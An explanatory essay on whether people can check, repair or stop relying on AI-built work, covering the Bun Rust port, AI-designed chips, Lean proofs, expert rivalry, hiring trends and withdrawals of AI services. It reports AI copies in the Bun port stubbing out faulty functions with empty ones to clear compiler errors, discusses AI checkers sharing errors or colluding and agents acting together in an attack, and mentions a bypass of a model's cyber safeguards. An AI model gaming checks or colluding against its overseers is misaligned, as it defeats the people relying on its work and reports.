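Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the web's main programming language, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language that makes programmers manage the computer's memory largely by hand, and small mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, automatically rejects many such mistakes, but translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he had Anthropic's AI model Claude do it in eleven days in May 2026, for around $165,000.

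Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files. For each piece, one copy wrote the code and two others, which saw only the changes, had to assume the code was wrong and find out why. The copies also fixed the roughly 16,000 compiler errors that resulted. At one point they did this by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions. Finally, they worked through Bun's tests until all passed.

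The finished change added just over a million lines. A person reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would have needed about 250 working days to read it. Sumner compared a lot of the code with the original, but he relied mostly on the AI reviewers and on the tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests missed at least 19 faults that the old version did not have. In one place, the old program did a necessary job as part of a check. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version that users receive, so their version silently skipped the job, while the developers' version still worked.

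Sumner has since fixed all 19, and he reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But Anthropic has trusted the new version enough to put it in its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026), a programmer, found evidence of it in his own copy.

The port is good evidence that people can audit far more AI-written code than they can read. But it was unusually easy to audit, because people had already written a program that did the same job and a huge set of tests for it. Claude also translated the code file by file, so anyone who knew the old code could navigate the new code. If AI had designed Bun from scratch, Sumner would have had nothing to compare it with, and no colleague would have known the layout in advance.

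### Repairing it later

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether other people can work with AI-assisted code. One group of developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then gave each new participant one of these versions, chosen at random, to extend without AI. Of the 151 people in the experiment, 95 percent were professionals. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and produced code of similar quality.

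That is reassuring about the AI assistants of late 2024, when the experiment took place. They mostly completed lines or answered questions, and a developer still put the program together, whereas today's coding agents can write whole programs. The experiment also involved only one feature of a web application, which is much easier to learn than a company's entire codebase.

Other studies are less encouraging, though none measures repair as directly. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) reports that code needed more rework to meet open-source projects' standards after the projects adopted the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less. If that continued, the people best able to repair a program would spend less and less time writing it.

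People also feel less ownership of AI-assisted code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 45 percent of their code their own, compared with 81 percent for students who had used Google. This may affect repairs, because developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt they could fix urgent problems faster in code they knew deeply. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 57 practitioners. Some said AI had made problems harder to find and fix, although nearly three-quarters said it had transformed their work, mostly for the better. Feeling less ownership of code doesn't prove that people are less able to fix it, but it fits with Shen and Tamkin's finding that learning with AI hurt developers' debugging most.

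None of these researchers tested whether a team could repair, without AI help, a large program that AI agents wrote years earlier. That case matters most for reversal, but such programs have hardly existed long enough to test it.

### Chips that work for no obvious reason

Some AI-made designs are hard to understand even though they are small. Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals, contain tiny metal structures that guide electromagnetic waves. An engineer normally picks a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjusts it until it behaves as she wants. In inverse design, she instead specifies the behaviour and a computer searches for a shape that produces it.

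In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would respond to waves, far faster than a conventional simulation could. A search program could then try huge numbers of patterns and find a design within minutes. These designs look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton University, said in the university's announcement that people cannot really understand them, but they can work better than conventional designs. He added that the method also produces faulty designs, which human designers still have to correct.

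Engineers can check an AI-designed chip by simulating it with the known equations of electromagnetism, then making one and measuring it. Nobody repairs a metal pattern a fraction of a millimetre across, so they replace a faulty chip with another made from the same file. If they lost the AI, they could keep making the chips they had, and for new ones they could go back to coils and accept lower performance. But they couldn't tell from the AI's pattern which part to change when a customer wants a different frequency.

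AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, produced a much more readable design. It suggested removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and it wrote the change in the language that chip engineers ordinarily use. Google's engineers verified that the circuit still gave the right answers and included the change in a forthcoming chip. The software Google already uses to turn such designs into circuits would have found the same saving later, so the change was within reach of people and their existing tools. AI can therefore give engineers a chip they understand completely or one they can only measure, depending partly on what they ask for.

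### Proofs that a computer has checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took computing power equal to roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Referees often need months to check one difficult proof, so mathematicians could not check all of these soon. As a partial substitute, OpenAI supplied versions of about 42 percent of the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

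Lean is a language for writing a theorem and its proof so exactly that a computer can check every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. Anybody with the file can rerun it on an ordinary computer, so mathematicians could check an AI's proof without using the AI that wrote it.

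Lean's check does not guarantee that the theorem is the one people had in mind. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" in Lean to include every odd number, the conjecture would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. To catch the mistake, a person would have to read the definitions but not the proof.

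People must also make sure that the proof the computer checked is the one in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and supplied a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who worked through the 166-page written proof were not studying the argument that the computer had approved.

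A proof without a Lean version takes as long to check as it always did. A day after publishing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a wrong sign ruined a central argument in one and the other two built on it. It also corrected fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, one of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about the ones that no computer has checked.

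A correct proof doesn't necessarily teach people much. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. A mathematician who can check that a proof is correct but doesn't understand why it works can't rebuild it or adapt its method to the next problem, so she has to go back to the AI.

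Some AI proofs are easier to absorb. Scientific American reports that mathematicians traced the key step in one to ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that a co-author of the later paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". If much of what AI finds is a new combination of known ideas, people could learn it as Go professionals learned from their programs. Superintelligent AI might also write proofs that are easier to follow, if people asked for them and were willing to wait.

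### Checking without understanding

People have never needed to understand everything they rely on. No single person understands a whole national power grid, or all the decades-old software that many banks still use to record payments. When almost all of Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restored it by the next morning, although investigators took months to explain the failure. Each crew knew its own part of the grid and what the neighbouring parts were supposed to do. If people can test AI-made systems, prove important facts about them and divide them into parts with clear boundaries, they might manage them just as well.

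Dividing a system into parts is probably the most useful of these precautions for someone who wants to stop depending on AI. An engineer can replace one of Karahan's metal patterns with an ordinary coil without knowing why the pattern worked, because she knows what signal goes in and what must come out. But a designer who ignores the boundaries between parts can often make a product smaller or faster, so a company that asks AI only for the best performance may get a design with no parts that anyone could replace.

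Tests and proofs need a correct specification of what the system is supposed to do, and specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose a bank asks for a program that sorts the day's payments by size, and requires only that each payment in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that deletes all the payments meets that requirement, so the bank must also require that the output contain exactly the same payments as the input. The bank will probably remember to add this for a list, but a specification for running a hospital or a power grid would need thousands of such requirements, including many that nobody has written down because human staff take them for granted.

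Proving that software meets even a good specification has also taken a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the time spent developing the tools for it. AI is likely to make this work much faster, as it has with mathematical proofs. Deciding what to prove would then be the harder job, and people who asked AI to do that too would need some other way to check its answer. Having one AI system oversee a more capable one would help only as long as the oversight remained reliable.

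Old banking software also differs from a superintelligent AI's code in having human authors. A bank could once have asked the people who wrote its forty-year-old program how it worked, and before 2000 some companies brought programmers out of retirement to correct dates. People die and forget things, and Fogbank's first makers probably never knew that their material needed its impurity. But somebody understood each part of the old program well enough to write it, so another person could expect to understand it too, which nobody can assume about a part that a superintelligent AI wrote.

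People can question an AI at any hour about any line of code it wrote, which they can't do with a retired programmer. But its answer may be wrong, and someone who is trying to stop relying on an AI gains little from having to ask it how everything works. The AI may also be unavailable. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when its writer, Gergely, met Sumner, US export controls had temporarily made the model used for the port unavailable. The people who publish an AI's work can't always explain it as an author could. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of ten proofs but says that AI generated the arguments. Its staff can promise to correct a mistake, but they may not be able to explain an argument they did not think of.

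Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy for AI companies, which other organisations could copy. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behaviour without using AI. They would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model, which nobody in the industry can fully explain. If they failed, they would have to stop building on the work until they understood it, and a team that kept failing would lose permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for the most advanced AI that makes continued development depend on such a test.

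Their audits would slow companies down, partly by design, and a company whose rivals had no such rule would be tempted to drop the audits. The audits would also test whether people can explain a system, which is easier than repairing it in an emergency. To test repair, a company could plant a fault in a copy of the system and give a team a day to fix it with the AI switched off. If the team failed, the company would know that it needed a simpler version to fall back on. Bun's users have one for now, because the last version in Zig still works, although it leaks memory. But each month they write more programs that rely on the new version, and fewer of those programs will run on the old one.

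## Whether rival experts would remain

A company that cannot check what its AI has built could ask someone else to check it. People have long protected themselves from experts by seeing a second doctor or getting quotes from several builders. Rivals expose an expert's mistakes and make a client's threat to dismiss the expert credible.

The ruler who could not read his own accounts accepted any advice that left him less than *L* worse off, where *L* was what he would lose without his treasurer's work. If he would lose only 1 by switching to a second treasurer, *L* would fall from 10 to 1, and he would refuse any advice that left him more than 1 worse off. He might never have to dismiss the first treasurer, who would behave better because he knew he could be replaced. But the second treasurer would have to know the accounts well enough to take over, and not be secretly working with the first.

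Rival experts expose each other's errors because they gain from doing so. A surveyor who finds dry rot that another missed may win the other's clients. A house buyer who knows nothing about dry rot can still see that the two reports disagree and ask someone to lift the floorboards.

### Advice from two biased experts

Economists have worked out when a decision-maker can get the truth from experts who would all like to mislead her. They call such advice "cheap talk", because the expert loses nothing just by saying one thing instead of another.

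*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies experts who know exactly what would be best for the decision-maker but want something else. For example, a minister deciding how much to spend on a road might consult an engineer who likes big roads. She knows he exaggerates and discounts what he says, so she learns roughly, but not exactly, how much the road needs. Consulting a second engineer who also likes big roads never helps, but consulting one who likes small roads always does. She still won't learn everything if the engineers speak one after the other and only once each, but she may if they can answer each other.

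*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that the minister can do better if she has two decisions to make. Suppose she is also building a harbour. The road engineer wants her to spend 4 million too much on the road but has no wish to waste money on the harbour, while the harbour engineer wants her to overspend only on the harbour. She asks each engineer what the other's project needs. Neither gains by lying about the other's project, so she learns both figures, however much each engineer wants her to overspend on his own.

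This also works if each engineer wants extra money for both projects, as long as they want it in different proportions. Let *R* and *H* be the amounts the road and harbour really need. Say the road engineer wants an extra 2 million for the road and 1 million for the harbour, while the harbour engineer wants an extra 1 million for the road and 2 million for the harbour. The minister then asks the road engineer for *R* + 2*H* and the harbour engineer for 2*R* + *H*. If *R* is 10 million and *H* is 7 million, the honest answers are 24 million and 27 million, and she can work out both amounts from them.

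If the road engineer says 27 instead of 24, the minister will spend 9 on each project. The engineer wanted 12 for the road and 8 for the harbour, so his dissatisfaction, measured as the sum of the squared differences from what he wanted, rises from 5 to 10. Saying 21 would also raise it to 10. But if both engineers wanted extra money in the same proportions, the minister's two questions would be the same, and she would have one equation with two unknowns.

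This works only if the engineers don't make a deal. In the simpler example, each honest engineer gets 4 million less for his own project than he wanted, so his dissatisfaction is 16. If each instead agreed to add 2 million to his estimate for the other's project, he would be 2 million short on his own project and see 2 million wasted on the other. His dissatisfaction would fall to 8, and the minister would overspend by 4 million.

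Experts with opposed interests can inform a decision-maker in practice too. In an earlier draft, Battaglini (1999) gave the example of the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter emissions limits presented a great deal of evidence about health and said almost nothing about jobs, while their opponents argued almost entirely about jobs. The House learned a good deal from both sides together.

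The House also knew roughly what each side wanted. The minister likewise needs to know roughly what her engineers want so that she can choose her questions. People who did not know what a superintelligent AI was trying to achieve would not know which questions it had a reason to answer honestly.

### Whether people would still train

Human experts can act as rivals to AI only if people keep becoming experts. Training takes years, so people decide whether to start it by guessing what the skill will be worth later. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work.

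A student might pay 60,000 dollars to train as a translator and then earn an extra 10,000 dollars a year, or 300,000 dollars over thirty years. If she expects AI to take the work after five years, she would expect to earn only an extra 50,000 dollars, less than her training would cost, so she trains for something else, even if no AI can do the job yet. If most students reason as she does, clients who would have preferred a human translator will struggle to find one and will use AI instead, even if the students' forecast was wrong.

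If a wrong forecast about AI leads to a shortage of experts, their pay can rise and attract new trainees. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. Hospitals kept training them, and American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. But higher pay can correct a shortage only while there are experts left to teach the trainees.

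Employers also have to be willing to hire beginners. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that automating entry-level work can raise output now but reduce the skills of later generations, because juniors learn from senior colleagues while doing that work. For instance, a law firm might pay a trainee 50,000 dollars a year for contract-checking worth 45,000, and accept the loss because she may become a good lawyer. Once AI can check the same contracts for 1,000 dollars, the firm loses 49,000 a year on her, and another firm may hire her as soon as she is useful. Every firm would rather hire trained lawyers than train them, and eventually there are none to hire. Trainees who do get jobs may also learn less if AI does the work they would have practised on, as the experiments on never-skilling suggest.

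According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), firms still have a reason to keep training people, because somebody has to take over when the AI fails, meets an unfamiliar case or is unavailable. Some institutions make staff handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they may use it, and the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. Workers who can easily change jobs may also leave an employer that teaches them nothing.

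Firms have less reason to keep human experts as backup as AI improves. A firm whose AI fails every week will pay skilled people to stand by, but a firm whose AI fails once in ten years may decide that they cost too much. Even if it keeps them, they will be badly out of practice when the AI does fail.

### What the hiring figures show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for early signs of this in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with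 the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the records contain no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work. Employment of young people fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced people grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. But only today's beginners could acquire that tacit knowledge for the future.

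Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work rather than AI for weak junior hiring. They studied records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Beginners need supervision and learn a lot by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone is at home. Once they accounted for remote work, the link between AI and weak junior hiring disappeared, although they don't rule out that AI plays some part, according to The Irish Times (2026). The timing also supports their explanation, because juniors' share of new hires had already fallen by about five percentage points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out (Forklightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

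Software engineers at one large company got about 20 percent more feedback if they sat near their colleagues, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study described in WQCS's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). When the company went remote, feedback fell sharply, and it began hiring engineers who were about ten years older. It went back to hiring new graduates after it called its staff back to the office. The researchers estimated that remote work explained nearly two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024.

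AI can't have caused a decline that started before most employers had heard of it. But remote work does not easily explain why the gap kept widening in 2026, years after offices had emptied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they control for remote work but shrinks when they control for education. They also report that some of the trends began before ChatGPT and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, they say they cannot yet tell whether AI is the cause. Both AI and remote work probably contribute, but nobody has convincingly measured how much.

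How easily this can be reversed depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, companies can bring people back to the office and start training them again, as the software company did. They would have less reason to do so if AI were doing the beginners' work for almost nothing.

Unemployment among young American graduates has also risen, from about 4 percent before the pandemic to close to 6 percent at the end of 2025 (Tedeschi, 2026, *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*). It now seems to be easing. Employment has fallen slightly more among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work with AI, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

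Unemployment figures don't show whether people are still learning a trade. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, unemployment doesn't rise, but one fewer person learns to program. To find out whether human experts will remain, researchers would need to count how many people enter each skilled trade and test what they can do without AI after five or ten years.

### Experts who would stay anyway

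Some human experts would probably remain even if AI did their work better and more cheaply. The law may require a person to sign a prescription or fly a passenger plane. People may prefer a human teacher or priest. Some people practise a skill because they enjoy it. Children still work hard at chess decades after programs overtook the best players, partly because people like to watch other people play.

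Legal protection can preserve an expert's job without preserving the skill. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, accept code written by AI if a person reviews it and takes responsibility for it. A person who reviews the code carefully will stay skilled. If she approves everything without checking, she will come to depend on the AI as the ruler depended on his treasurer, and a law requiring her review would preserve only her formal approval. To protect expertise, a rule would also have to require some work without AI.

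People keep up skills that they or their audiences value for their own sake. Few people value running a sewage works that way, and its users care only that it works. A few hobbyists might still preserve the knowledge, as the Baffin Island migrants did for the Polar Inuit. These hobbyists could teach others, but they could not take over a country's sewage works at a month's notice, so they would hardly make it easier to threaten to dismiss an AI supplier.

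### Whether rival AI systems make the same mistakes

If rival human experts disappeared, people could still ask one AI system to check another. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems miss the same things. Suppose a hospital has two AI systems look for faults in software that contains 1,000 of them, and each system misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, the second should miss about 10 of the 100 faults that the first missed. If it misses 60 of them instead, a hospital that assumed independence would expect 10 faults to remain but would actually have 60, which is still fewer than the 100 it would have with only one system.

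Researchers measure this overlap with a number called error consistency,

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two systems are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A *k* of 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always fail together. In the hospital with 60 remaining faults, both systems find 86 percent of the faults and both miss 6 percent, so *c*ₒ is 0.92. *c*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, which makes *k* about 0.56.

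Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They used two multiple-choice tests to compare each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. This is worrying because people are likely to rely on AI checkers most when the systems being checked are very capable.

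Goel and colleagues also had models judge one another's written answers. The judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

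*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The 60 percent in the hospital example measures something else, the share of the first system's misses that the second also misses. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, but accurate models from different companies also shared many mistakes.

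Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each used AI to choose the top quarter of applicants to interview. If 20 employers chose independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the applicant could not count on another to correct the mistake.

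Human experts also make the same mistakes, but apparently less often than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Voting among several models therefore helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among AI-written programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have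 if their failures had been independent. Combining programs from different models still worked better than combining programs from the same model.

Buying a second AI checker from a different company does not guarantee that it will make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) added a checker from another model family, but the checkers' errors overlapped as much as before. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to identify pairs of models that fail more independently by comparing how 38 models respond to open-ended prompts. A hospital could use such a test to choose its second system based on how it behaves rather than which company made it.

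*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that the measured similarity between models depends on what one counts as independent, and can almost disappear under a different baseline. For example, two pupils may both miss the hardest question in an exam because it is hard, without having copied or learned the same bad method. This objection matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters less to the hospital, whose software still has 60 faults whatever the reason.

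Most of these studies used multiple-choice tests, and all of them used systems far short of superintelligence. The researchers could also look up the right answers, but people who relied on superintelligent AI might be unable to count the faults that both systems missed. They would then not know how much protection the second system gave them.

AI systems might also cooperate on purpose, as the road and harbour engineers could. Many AI agents acted together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so people can't assume that separate systems will act independently. Preventing two AI advisers from communicating may not be enough if they are copies of one model, because each might correctly guess what the other will say. A user would be safer with systems that come from different developers, have different aims and cannot communicate, but she would have to trust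 the developers about much of this.

### Changing supplier

Rival AI systems can make a threat to dismiss one of them credible even if they all make the same mistakes. A customer whose supplier doubles its prices needs a competitor who can do the job, even if that competitor makes the same mistakes as the supplier.

Customers can also switch to open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a model). Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer cannot take it back. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best models overall. The gap may have changed since, and a developer of open models can decide not to publish its next model.

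In the town with the AI-run waterworks, the AI system did work worth 20 a year and was improving by 20 percent a year, so a system three months behind would do work worth about 19.1. If the town switched to that system, it would lose about 0.9 a year at first, plus the cost of the move, which customers who have changed AI suppliers also faced. If it put its trainee in charge instead, it would lose 16 in the first year, and the loss would keep growing.

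With a rival system available, the town can bargain over the price, refuse bad terms and survive the supplier's bankruptcy. In the ruler's terms, *L* has fallen from 16 to about 1 for decisions about which AI to use, but it is still 16 for decisions about whether to use AI at all. If all the available systems favoured a policy that the townspeople disliked, or had the same hidden fault, switching between them would not help.

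Having several suppliers could even deepen the town's dependence on AI. A council that fears losing its only supplier has a reason to keep a few engineers in practice. Once it has three suppliers, it may decide the engineers are an unnecessary expense. It could then replace any supplier within weeks, but nobody in the town could run the waterworks without one.

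## What happened when AI services were withdrawn

The town with three AI suppliers would find out how much it needed AI only if all three stopped at once. Nobody has run that experiment, but since 2023 governments and AI companies have cut people off from particular AI services, sometimes within hours. Sudden cut-offs are informative because users don't choose them. People who give up an AI system voluntarily may wait for a quiet month or a better alternative, but a sudden cut-off also affects people who are unprepared. Researchers can compare people who lost a service with similar people who kept it, and see what those who lost it used instead, how much less they got done and how soon they recovered.

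### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after answering the authority's objections. Programmers were the easiest users to study because many work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first estimate in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), before Italy's ban ended. They later replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for longer. All three papers compare Italian developers with those in nearby countries that had no ban.

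| | Developers | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | About a week on either side of the start | Half as likely to publish a finished program for two working days, then back to normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and after the start | No clear change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | 6.4 percent less activity during the ban, then back to normal |

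The halving in the first row concerns a rare event. On a typical day about 2.4 percent of these developers published a finished version of a program for others to download, and the ban cut that by about 1.2 percentage points. The drop occurred only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on GitHub did not measurably change. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had lost time looking for ways round the ban. Italians searched Google more for virtual private networks, which can make a computer appear to be in another country, and more of them used Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

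In the later version, the clearest overall loss was that developers closed "issues", the bug reports and requests that users send to a project, less often. The chance that a developer closed one on a given day fell from about 1.4 to 1.0 percent. But less experienced developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that took a long time to correct, or had distracted them.

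Bonabi and colleagues report the opposite for novices, whose output fell by 15.2 percent and did not fully recover after the ban. The two papers define output differently, and four days may be too short for a decline to appear. A beginner could spend the first few days finishing code she already understood and get stuck only when she started something new.

It is unclear whether Italian developers adapted during the ban. Compared with the last week before it, their activity was about 8 percent lower in the first week, 3 percent lower in the second, 1 percent lower in the third and 7 percent lower in the fourth. Each estimate is uncertain by several percentage points, so the apparent recovery and the relapse may both be noise. Four weeks at 6.4 percent below normal add up to about a quarter of a week's work. Once ChatGPT returned, activity went back to its earlier level but not above it, so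 developers did not make up that work in the following month.

These averages probably understate the effect on ChatGPT's regular users, because they include developers who never used it and others who got around the ban. If only a third of the developers had been using it, a 6.4 percent average fall across all developers would mean an average fall of about 19 percent among those users.

Some may also have switched to another AI. GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy, though the papers disagree about whether rival chatbots were available. To check for switching, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Activity fell by 5.2 percent in the first group and 8.5 percent in the second. They take the similarity as evidence that few people switched. Activity fell less where Copilot was fully supported, as one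 would expect if some people did switch, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The papers compare Italian programmers' work during the ban with their work in weeks when they had ChatGPT, not with their work before it existed, so the results aren't evidence that the programmers had lost any skill. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the ban began, and most of the developers had learned to program without it.

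### Four days without a chatbot

By 2025 some people relied on chatbots throughout their working day. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using them for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Most were students, and the others included a junior developer, an English teacher and a DJ.

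Some went back to search engines, which they now found laborious, or asked other people, which they had been avoiding because they feared being a nuisance. Two of them found the human help better. Others accepted worse work. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided the emails didn't have to be perfect. She also put tasks off until the study was over. Several people felt that they understood their work better, and that it was more their own, when they had done all of it themselves.

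The developer described himself as one "who can't even catch a bug", because he had been copying code back and forth without understanding it. An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if a programming assignment had been due that week, since she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She would have had to learn to program, not just wait four days, and she admitted she had little desire to learn.

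The diaries cover only ten participants, so they can't show how common any of this is, and the study did not measure how much the participants produced. As her remark suggests, people who expected to suffer most from losing AI had a reason not to volunteer. Everyone also knew that the chatbots would be back on the fifth day, so it was sensible to postpone work that they would otherwise have had to do without them. Oh and colleagues think the participants' difficulties came from working routines built around instant help rather than from lost skill.

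### A model that vanished after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. Officials had learned of a way to get past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

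*Grounded*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and that by 9:59 that evening programs calling Fable 5 were getting an error message pointing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. People using a chat window could switch models themselves, but companies first had to find out which of their internal tools and customer services used Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check model names, aliases and the rules their software used to choose a model.

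The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. After the first week, many subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 separately.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the 19-day suspension to test whether a better model makes programmers more productive. It studied users of Claude Code, a tool that by default labels each change with the name of the model that helped write it. During the suspension, many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8. The study compared day-to-day shifts in the rate at which projects merged their changes with those in a control group, and did not find that the better model got more work done. Ordinary model upgrades, which involved no interruption, gave the same result.

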